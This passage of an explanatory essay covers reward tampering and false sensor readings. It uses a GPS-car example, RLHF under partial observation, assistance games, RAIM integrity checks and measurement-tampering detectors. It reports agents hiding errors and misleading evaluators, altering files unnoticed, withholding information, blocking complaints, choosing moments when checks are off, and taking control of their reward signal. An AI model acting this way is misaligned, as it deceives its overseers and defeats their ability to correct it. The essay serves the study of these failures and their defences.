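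Stopping now looks bad because it produces the same log as a hidden failure. The agent instead learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail and to log everything, which is called overjustification. The full log shows that it has hidden nothing. With a success rate this low, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, since it sometimes produces a visible success and otherwise produces the same silent log.

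The evaluator's belief could have been reasonable at first. Suppose an untrained agent picks each of the three options equally often, and the installation succeeds half the time. A silent log then comes from stopping twice as often as from a hidden failure, so the evaluator is right to put the chance of a hidden failure at one in three. Feedback based on that belief trains the agent to hide errors, after which every silent log means a hidden failure and the one-in-three estimate is wrong. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about the environment would give feedback that matched the true return, but they call this case unrealistic.

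In training with a simulated evaluator, the agent in the CUDA example switched between hiding and logging errors exactly where the theory predicted. This confirms the calculation, but it isn't evidence of how suspicious real people are of a silent log.

### Evidence from language models

Lang and Forré cite several experiments from 2024 as examples from real training runs. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues, a language model altered a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, so the evaluator believed a checklist was complete. Wen and colleagues had human evaluators with limited time or expertise judge answers to questions and programming tasks, and the models led them to think the work was better than it was. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the agent learned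 to approach the ghost.

Wen and colleagues' result is the most relevant to current practice, because the evaluators were people who could in principle have checked the work. It also shows that an evaluator's view can be partial even when nothing blocks it. An evaluator who has the whole program on the screen but no time to test it is in much the same position as one who sees only a log. All three experiments show that the effect occurs in trained systems, but they are two years old and so are a poor guide to its size in 2026 models.

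### What the feedback still reveals

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it assumes a full view. If the designers knew how the evaluator's beliefs depended on the observations, they could look for a return function that would lead a person with those beliefs to make the choices they actually made. Lang and colleagues prove exactly how much this can recover. Let **Γ** be the operation that turns rewards for states into returns for trajectories, and **B** the one that averages returns over the evaluator's beliefs. The choices determine the true return, up to a constant, if and only if

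ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** = {0}

Any change to the rewards that alters the returns must also alter the evaluator's estimate for at least one observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of changes that violate this condition the ambiguity.

In the CUDA example, the evaluator's choices are consistent with more than one set of values. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, and both versions are worth 11. Suppose the evaluator considers them equally likely. If the version with discarded errors were instead worth 21 and the other 1, the average would still be 11, and the evaluator would make the same choices. But an agent trained on those values would discard errors, since that would be worth 8 on average and logging them would be worth −1.5. No amount of feedback can rule out those values, even if the designers' model of the evaluator is perfect.

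In another example, the agent installs Python and then, optionally, a package called NumPy. By default the installer reports only errors, so a log that ends after Python could mean that NumPy installed without errors or that the agent never tried to install it. The other logs supply enough information to work out what each outcome is worth, which removes the ambiguity about their value.

Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulated settings, two from each example. Standard RLHF never chose the best policy. When the program used the correct belief model, it found the best policy in three settings. In the fourth, a CUDA setting, it still hid errors because of the ambiguity. One of the three successful settings also had ambiguity, and they attributed that success to luck.

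### When the belief model is wrong

Designers will rarely know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred return. But the constant of proportionality can be large, as a short calculation from their NumPy example shows.

Once the agent has installed Python, installing NumPy is worth a further 5 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, each with a probability of 50%. The agent can also turn on verbose logging, which proves success but annoys the evaluator and lowers the value of a successful installation by 1. On average, installing NumPy is therefore worth 2 without verbose logging and 1.5 with it, while stopping is worth 0.

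Suppose the evaluator believes a silent log means success only 10% of the time, and so values a silent log at 0.5. Designers who know the 10% figure divide 0.5 by 0.1 and correctly infer that a quiet success is worth 5. Designers who assume 20% infer 2.5, which makes the quiet installation seem worth only 0.75, so they train an agent that logs verbosely, as standard RLHF would have. If the true figure were 80% and the designers assumed 90%, an error of the same size, they would infer 4.44 and still train the right behaviour. Underestimating the figure does no harm here, because it only makes the quiet installation look more valuable than it is.

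A more basic difficulty is that nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré replace such beliefs with features, such as "the hand has grasped the ball". Each trajectory ξ has a true strength λ(ξ, ω) for each feature ω, the evaluator who sees observation o believes in a strength ε(o, ω), and R(ω) is how much they value the feature:

true return = Σ λ(ξ, ω) R(ω)

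feedback = Σ ε(o, ω) R(ω)

Suppose an evaluator sees the hovering hand, believes that a grasp is present with strength 1, and gives feedback of 1. Standard RLHF assigns a reward of 1 to hovering. A program that uses the belief model assigns it to grasping instead. Since the true strength of grasping in this trajectory is 0, hovering earns 0, while a real grasp would earn 1.

Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the true return if the feature strengths of every possible trajectory are a linear combination of the feature strengths that the evaluator would believe in after different possible observations. These beliefs don't have to be accurate, but they have to vary enough. If the evaluator always believes that the ball has been both grasped and lifted, or neither, the feedback can't show how much of the reward comes from grasping and how much from lifting.

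The method also requires the program to know the true feature strengths. This is easy in a simulator, but with a real robot, determining whether the hand has grasped the ball is most of the original problem. Once the program knows that, the evaluator adds only how valuable a grasp is. Lang and Forré hope that the internal representations of large pretrained models could supply the features, but the proposal is preliminary and their paper is theoretical.

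If the designers wrongly assume that the evaluator sees the hand hovering, the belief model gives no protection, and the program repeats the original mistake of taking positive feedback as a sign that people like a hand in front of a ball. Lang and Forré introduce "covering" for cases where designers know less exactly what the evaluator believes. A model covers the evaluator's true belief model if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. They prove that a covering model can replace the true one, provided that the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the covering model. For example, a model that distinguishes left-handed from right-handed grasps can cover an evaluator who thinks only of grasps. But each extra distinction makes it harder to determine the evaluator's values from the feedback, so designers can't keep adding features until they are sure of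 covering the evaluator.

### An assistant that shares the human's goal

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can try to obscure an evaluator's view without pursuing a false reading. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant work towards the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. An assistant's action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give the human more information about the state.

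Emmons and colleagues prove that even the best possible assistant, paired with the best possible human, sometimes has to interfere with what the human observes. Suppose an assistant knows that a boiler valve is about to fail, but can only communicate this by covering the pressure gauge or leaving it in view. If the human knows that the assistant covers the gauge only when a valve is about to fail, a covered gauge serves as a warning that may be more useful than the pressure reading. They also prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference if one judges the assistant's whole policy instead of its individual actions.

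An assistant may also interfere with what the human observes in order to learn what the human wants. If one of two apples is visibly rotten, a person's choice between them doesn't show which variety they prefer. Hiding the rot would make the choice informative, but the person might then pick the rotten apple. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the human can tell the assistant their preferences directly.

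Human error can also give the assistant an incentive to withhold information. Suppose option A is always better than option B, by either 1 or 9 with equal probability, and the human chooses by the formula above with β = 1. If they don't know which case they are in, they act on the average advantage of 5 and choose wrongly less than 1% of the time. If the assistant tells them, they choose wrongly 27% of the time when the advantage is 1 and almost never when it is 9. Telling them lowers the average gain from 4.97 to 4.86, so an assistant that wants the best outcome would withhold the information.

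Interference does not always give the human false beliefs. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy can keep calibrated beliefs, so that things the human considers 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Interference only leaves this human less certain than they could have been. The evaluator in the CUDA example was misled because they did not know that the agent discarded its errors.

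In an experimental model, Emmons and colleagues found that interference let the assistant pass on private information but destroyed other information the human could have used. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to interfere.

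## Ways to keep a false reading from counting as success

The car's reward function uses only the receiver's readings, so it can count a stop in the wrong street as success even when a passenger could see the mistake from the window. Designers can change what the reward function scores, let a person correct it, or test the readings before the reward function uses them.

### Scoring imagined futures

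An agent can use its current reward function to score imagined future sequences of actions and readings. Everitt and Hutter called this simulation optimisation. Everitt and colleagues later renamed it current-RF optimisation and traced it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

An ordinary agent maximises the rewards it expects to receive, Σ γᵏrₖ. At time t, an agent that uses simulation optimisation instead maximises

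Σ γᵏ Rₜ(a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

where Rₜ is its current reward function and the a's and o's are actions and readings. Suppose the GPS car could spend one step rewriting its reward function to give 1 for any reading, and then stay at the start.

| Plan | Value by rewards received | Value by current reward function | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the reward function | 9.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Park in the side street | 7.29 | 7.29 | 0 |
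| Drive to the destination | 3.49 | 3.49 | 3.49 |

Simulation optimisation removes the car's reason to rewrite its reward function, but the car then parks in the side street, which is no better for the passenger.

The method works for the reward function because the current function already exists when the car chooses its next action, so the action can't change it. But the readings come after the action, and they are all the function scores. A run of destination readings therefore gets the same score whether the car is at the destination, in the faulty car park, or at home with a receiver it has tampered with.

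Everitt and Hutter also propose that very capable agents search only among policies that use their original actions and readings. Otherwise, such an agent might build itself new sensors and controls and use them to stage convincing scenes for its original sensors. This restriction doesn't help with the GPS bug, because the car reaches the side street with its ordinary steering and reads its ordinary receiver.

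Simulation optimisation also affects whether an agent has a reason to resist repairs to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions, which differ in how they treat time-inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions, so it has a reason to keep the old one. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function will always guide it, so it has no reason to prevent an update, provided that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

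An engineer who has found the GPS bug could therefore update a TI-ignoring car's reward function so that the car park no longer counts as success. The car would have no reason to avoid this update, but it would still have a reason to avoid a new receiver, because its current reward function scores the GPS readings.

### Scoring the whole journey

A reward function that has the whole history of actions and readings can check whether that history could have led to the goal. According to Claim 11 in the paper by Everitt and colleagues, if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward function exists that avoids RF-input tampering. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history, so the function can compare each action with the one the policy would take and give reward only while they match.

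For the GPS car, the function could give reward only for ten moves east followed by waiting. The plan to park in the side street would fail at its first move. But a designer who could write this function could program the ten moves directly. The function would also give no reward to a car that took a detour round a closed road. Designers want a function that rewards arrival by any sensible route, and Claim 11 doesn't provide one.

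A more useful rule is to reject physically impossible readings, which designers can do without knowing where the fault is. Suppose the function gives reward for the destination reading only if the reported position has never moved more than one step at a time. In the car park the reading jumps 12 steps in one move, so parking there earns nothing, and the car drives to the destination.

Real receivers lose the signal in tunnels and then report a position further on, so the designers might allow a jump in position after a gap if the car had time to cover the distance. The car could exploit this by switching off its receiver at the start, parking in the side street, and switching the receiver back on at step 10, when a real journey would have ended. This plan is worth 0.9¹⁰ / 0.1 = 3.49, the same as driving to the destination, and it is worth more than driving if a red light adds one step to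 the real journey.

Checking the actions would expose this plan, because the car steered west instead of east. But the reward function would then need a map and a model of how steering moves the car, so it would be close to separately estimating the car's position.

### Scoring what the agent believes

To address the delusion box, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed scoring the agent's estimate of the state. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates its utility from that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged their happiness from that belief. Because he cared about the dogs, he had a reason to avoid anything that would make his belief about them wrong.

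In his notation, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where q is the learned model and z is a possible history of hidden states. The agent averages over what might really have happened.

Hibbard's first example has three switches that follow fixed rules, except that one takes the wrong position 1% of the time. The agent sees two of the switches and earns 1 whenever it correctly names the position of the third. It can also override its view to make the two visible switches appear in any position it chooses. With a clear view, it can always work out the third switch's position, because that switch copies the position one of the others had a step earlier. With the view overridden, it would not see the 1% errors, and they would accumulate. A short calculation from Hibbard's rules shows that after 70 steps the agent would be right only about 72% of the time. Hibbard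 proves that the agent does not use the override.

He acknowledges that he has shown this only in examples. The designers' description of the goal also has to match something in the agent's learned model, and it may not. If the environment is deterministic, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe it, so the agent has no reason to keep its sensors working.

For the GPS car, it matters more whether the agent has learned how its sensor fails. Hibbard's agent learns during training exactly what the override does to its view. The car will likewise not count the false reading as arrival if it has learned what its receiver does in the side street. Otherwise, it can still stop there by mistake. Belief-based rewards give the car the goal of arriving rather than of getting a reading that shows arrival, but a false reading can still mislead it.

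### A jump of three kilometres

Suppose the car has tracked its movements into the side street, 3 kilometres from the destination, and one second later the receiver shows the destination. A real journey would have required a speed of 10,800 km/h. The car can be at the destination only if its earlier position was wrong, and it gives this a probability of one in a million. As before, its model says that the receiver shows the destination 99% of the time at the destination and 0.1% of the time elsewhere. Bayes' rule gives

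10⁻⁶ × 0.99 / (10⁻⁶ × 0.99 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001

The car assigns a probability of only about 0.1% to having arrived, compared with 99.1% in the earlier example. If its reward at each step equals this probability, and the probability stays at 0.1%, then parking in the side street has a value of about 0.007.

As with the reflected signal, the outcome depends on whether the model treats repeated errors as independent. If it does, a second reading that places the car at the destination raises the probability that it is there to about 50%, and a third raises it to 99.9%, so the car stays. If the model instead attributes the jump to a lasting fault in the receiver, the car drives on.

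A car can't plan to deceive itself if it plans with the same beliefs that determine its reward. If it expects the car park to produce a false reading, it will discount that reading. This protection disappears if a separate state estimator determines the reward. Suppose the estimator treats errors as independent, but the planner has learned from earlier trips that readings in the car park always show the destination. The planner can predict that the estimator's probability will climb from 0.1% to 50% and then 99.9%. Parking in the side street is then worth 6.23, so the car goes there.

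### Can the reward function read the beliefs?

Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea for agents with a predictive model, which forecasts future readings. The reward function scores the model's belief state. They make two claims about such agents, assuming a fixed reward function and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions:

- Claim 12: a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model.
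- Claim 13: a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model.

Claim 12 raises a problem for the misled car, because correcting the car means updating its model of the receiver. A TI-considering car may have a reason to prevent that update, since its reward function might misinterpret the new model's beliefs, whereas a TI-ignoring car would accept it.

Claim 13 solves the problem of RF-input tampering only if the reward function can correctly classify belief states by whether the agent has completed the task. This is easy when the belief state is a list of places with a probability for each. But the belief state may be the internal state of a neural network, which consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers. If the reward function wrongly classifies some of these states as completion, the agent can seek them out. Everitt and colleagues argue that correct classification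 is at least possible in principle, because an agent that does not tamper with its model also keeps the relationship between states and belief states stable.

The belief state must also contain the relevant information. Training a model to predict readings can teach it to distinguish two places only if they can lead to different readings. The destination and the car park do, even though they give the same reading while the car is parked. After one move, the receiver shows the side street if the car started in the car park, and a neighbouring street if it started at the destination. If the bug followed the car and showed a consistent false journey, learning to predict readings would not teach the model to represent the car's real position.

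A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward function can capture every task that a belief-based one can. But beliefs are more practical for designers, who don't have to work out from a long list of readings where the car probably is, because the agent already does this to plan.

### A person who corrects the reward

Everitt and Hutter also describe agents whose reward comes from a reward predictor, a program that keeps learning from a person while the agent works. Suppose an agent can falsify its own readings but can't interfere with the person's feedback to the predictor. At first, the predictor gives the false readings a high reward. When the person notices the poor result and reports it, the predictor lowers the reward for them. The agent then has to do something useful or find another way to fool the predictor.

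They call this an imperfect defence. Its strength depends on how quickly the predictor learns and how easily the agent can find new tricks. Their argument is about corruption, but a fixed fault should be easier to handle. The car can't produce a new false reading after each complaint, so correcting the predictor once could be enough for that location.

The correction works only if the predictor's inputs differ between the two places. If the predictor has only the current reading, a complaint in the car park also lowers the reward at the real destination. After equal numbers of complaints and thanks, the predictor would give both places a reward of about ½, and the car would still prefer the nearer one. The predictor needs the earlier readings, a wheel counter, or some other input that differs between them.

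The delay also matters if the car can foresee the complaint. Suppose the correction takes effect after the car has collected n false rewards, and the car then drives the 13 steps to the destination. Going to the car park first is worth

7.29 − 5.23 × 0.9ⁿ

This is 3.48 for n = 3 and 3.86 for n = 4. Driving straight to the destination is worth 3.49, so the passenger has to complain within three steps. A passenger could realistically do that, but a delivery van might carry only parcels, and the complaint might not come until the next day.

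Whether the car takes future complaints into account depends on how the designers use the predictor. Everitt and Hutter compare three ways:

- A stationary reward function scores imagined futures using only the feedback received so far. The car would go to the side street on its first trip even if it knew that the passenger would object. It has no direct incentive to interfere with later feedback.
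- A dynamic reward function also includes the feedback that the agent expects. The car would avoid the side street if it expected a quick complaint. But with a naive predictor it could also gain by blocking the complaint or sending false praise.
- A counterfactual reward function uses the feedback that the agent would have received under a fixed default policy. The agent gains nothing directly by manipulating its actual feedback. But if the default policy is ordinary driving, it may never visit the car park, so the predictor gets no complaints about it.

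Slower learning would make the predictor harder to manipulate, but it would also delay genuine corrections. All three versions rely on a person who can judge the result, but an evaluator who sees only the car's log would have no reason to complain. The decoupled feedback discussed earlier, which is feedback about other situations, can help when one source is unreliable.

### Integrity checks in satellite navigation

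Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) is one method used in aircraft navigation to detect false GPS positions. The receiver checks satellite signals against one another. It needs signals from four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and the error in its clock. A fifth lets it test whether all the signals fit a single position, and a sixth lets it identify a faulty signal and exclude it. Basic RAIM assumes that no more than one satellite is faulty at a time.

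The receiver also calculates a protection level. The true position should lie within this distance of the reported position, except with a very small probability. Since the receiver can't measure its actual error, it calculates the protection level from the arrangement of the satellites and assumptions about how large errors usually are. Each phase of flight has an alert limit, the largest acceptable error. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the pilot can't rely on the position for that phase.

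The International Civil Aviation Organization's long-standing standards set the horizontal alert limit at 3.7 kilometres for cruising over land, 1.85 kilometres around an airport, and 556 metres for a non-precision approach, which gives the pilot no vertical guidance. The probability of a larger horizontal error without a timely warning must be at most one in ten million per hour. On a non-precision approach, the warning must come within ten seconds.

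A car's designers could likewise withhold the reward unless the signals agree and the protection level is below, say, 20 metres. The car would sometimes miss a reward it had earned, but that wouldn't draw it to the wrong place. This rule would catch many faults in satellite signals.

RAIM might not catch the GPS bug, because it compares the signals with one another and not with the car's real position. If the bug is in code that runs after the check, the signals in the car park agree and the receiver still outputs the wrong coordinates. Fake signals would also pass if they were all consistent with the car being at the destination. Mars Polar Lander's last sensor check had a similar gap.

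### One error in ten million hours

An error rate measured in ordinary driving says little about a car that looks for errors. Let d₀(s) be the share of ordinary driving time that cars spend in state s, and let p(s) be the probability of an undetected false arrival there. The ordinary error rate is

ε₀ = Σₛ d₀(s) p(s)

Another policy divides its time among states differently than ordinary drivers do. If its share of time in each state is at most k times theirs, its error rate is at most kε₀. This guarantee is useful only if k is small.

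Suppose 10,000 cars each drive for 1,000 hours a year, and together they spend one of those hours in the faulty car park. If their receivers are wrong only there, they are wrong for one hour in ten million. A car that stays in the car park permanently spends ten million times as large a share of its time there as the fleet does. The formula therefore allows an error rate of 100% for that car, and its receiver is in fact wrong all the time.

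Everitt and Hutter cite the general principle, Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The factor k shows how far a policy has moved from the conditions in which the measure was good. Methods that limit optimisation, such as quantilisation, can help by keeping k small. More test drives along ordinary routes would not help much, because they would measure ε₀ more precisely without changing k.

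The guarantee still holds under optimisation when the car can neither find nor predict the errors. If a satellite's clock fails at random, and the failure is equally likely to affect the car anywhere, no choice of route raises the error rate. But some weaknesses are predictable. Engineers can calculate the satellites' positions in advance, so pilots can look up forecasts of when RAIM will be unavailable. A car could use the same forecasts to choose a time when nothing would check its readings. If the designers withheld the reward whenever the check was unavailable, the car would gain nothing by doing this.

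### Learning to recognise a false success

Integrity checks require engineers to specify how good signals should behave. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could learn to recognise false successes without labelled examples of them. They built four collections of texts, in which each text describes a situation and the results of several measurements. When every measurement indicates success, the text is a "real positive" if the success occurred and a "fake positive" if it did not.

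The detector learns from a trusted set, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, in which some are wrong but not labeled as wrong. The researchers scored it by how often it ranked a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table uses the same kind of score for a preliminary task, predicting whether all the measurements would indicate success.

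| Dataset | Measurements | Training examples | Score for predicting measurements | Result for detecting fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 0.93 | Four methods beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find | 3,825 | 0.91 | Three methods beat the baselines but were far from perfect |
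| Text properties | Features of an edited text | 5,313 | 0.75 | Some methods beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | Results of software tests | 113,560 | 0.80 | No method beat the baselines |

In the first dataset, short programs describe a robber and a protector acting on a vault. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has altered the other two measurements so that they always indicate a diamond. In one passage of the paper, the best methods on this dataset come close to a detector trained on the true answers, but in another they fall well short of it.

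One of the methods trains a detector on failed tampering. If someone tampers with only two of the three measurements, the third disagrees, and the detector learns what such cases have in common. It then looks for the same signs in cases where all the measurements agree. This suits corruption, where an agent may try and fail before it succeeds. A fixed fault involves no attempts, so it may not leave these signs.

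The function correctness data are closest to a fixed fault. One program is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first instead. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, even though nobody has tampered with them. This was also the dataset where no method beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models being poor at judging the programs, so the result doesn't prove that fixed faults are harder to detect. But it doesn't support using these methods on the GPS bug either.

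They also used fixed datasets, in which no agent was trying to evade the detector. If a detector's output becomes part of the reward, an agent can search for false successes that the detector misses, just as it could search for the faulty car park.

### Newer detectors

Later work has mostly used mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual processing inside a model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests this approach on models trained to behave normally on some inputs and abnormally on others. The detectors learned from easy examples with correct labels and were then tested on harder ones. Some separated the two kinds of behaviour very well, but results varied a lot between models. The paper concludes that simple methods may work as weak detectors, but leaves open how reliable they would be in realistic settings.

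*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes a different way to compare an output with trusted examples, using influence functions, which estimate how far two examples depend on the same model parameters. An output that looks normal but depends on different parameters from the trusted examples would count as suspicious. If a car's reward came from a neural network, this might distinguish an arrival that the network recognised in the usual way from one that triggered a quirk in the network. It would be less useful if the fault were in the receiver, because the network would process a false destination reading exactly like a true one.

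*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) is closer to the GPS problem. It distinguishes measurement anomalies, which are errors in recording a variable, from mechanistic anomalies, which are changes in how some part of the world works. The method models them as different interventions on a causal graph and estimates which variable is anomalous and which type of anomaly it has. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on synthetic and real data.

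For example, suppose a car records its GPS position, its wheel rotations and the local street noise. If a lorry tows the car to the destination, the noise changes along with the position. If only the GPS reading changes, the noise still matches the side street, which suggests a measurement error. But a method that detects anomalies by learning what is normal from these records may miss the false reading if the car has parked in the side street every day since the records began.

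### Fixed faults and corruption compared

| Remedy | Fixed fault, such as the car park | Corruption by the agent | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation optimisation | No effect | Protects the reward function but not the sensors | The readings are true |
| History-based rewards | Can reject an impossible journey | Can reject readings that don't fit earlier ones | A false history differs from every real one |
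| Belief-based rewards | Work if the agent's model includes the fault | Remove the gain from readings the agent knows to be false | The reward function can read the beliefs |
| Human correction | One correction may be enough | Each new trick needs another correction | The person can judge the result and the agent can't control the feedback |
| Integrity monitoring | Catches signals that disagree | Catches tampering that makes signals disagree | The fault comes before the check |
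| Learned detection | No clear success | Some success on artificial examples | The agent can't search for the detector's mistakes |

An independent measurement of position, such as one from a wheel counter, would help with every remedy except simulation optimisation. The history could be checked against it, the belief could be updated using it as further evidence, and the reward predictor could use it to tell the two places apart. It could also reveal a bug that comes after the RAIM check.

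Simulation optimisation does not solve the problem in the car park example, but the other remedies may depend on it. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent maximising its reward signal has an incentive to take control of that signal. A car that could do this would not need to fool the wheel counter or the passenger.
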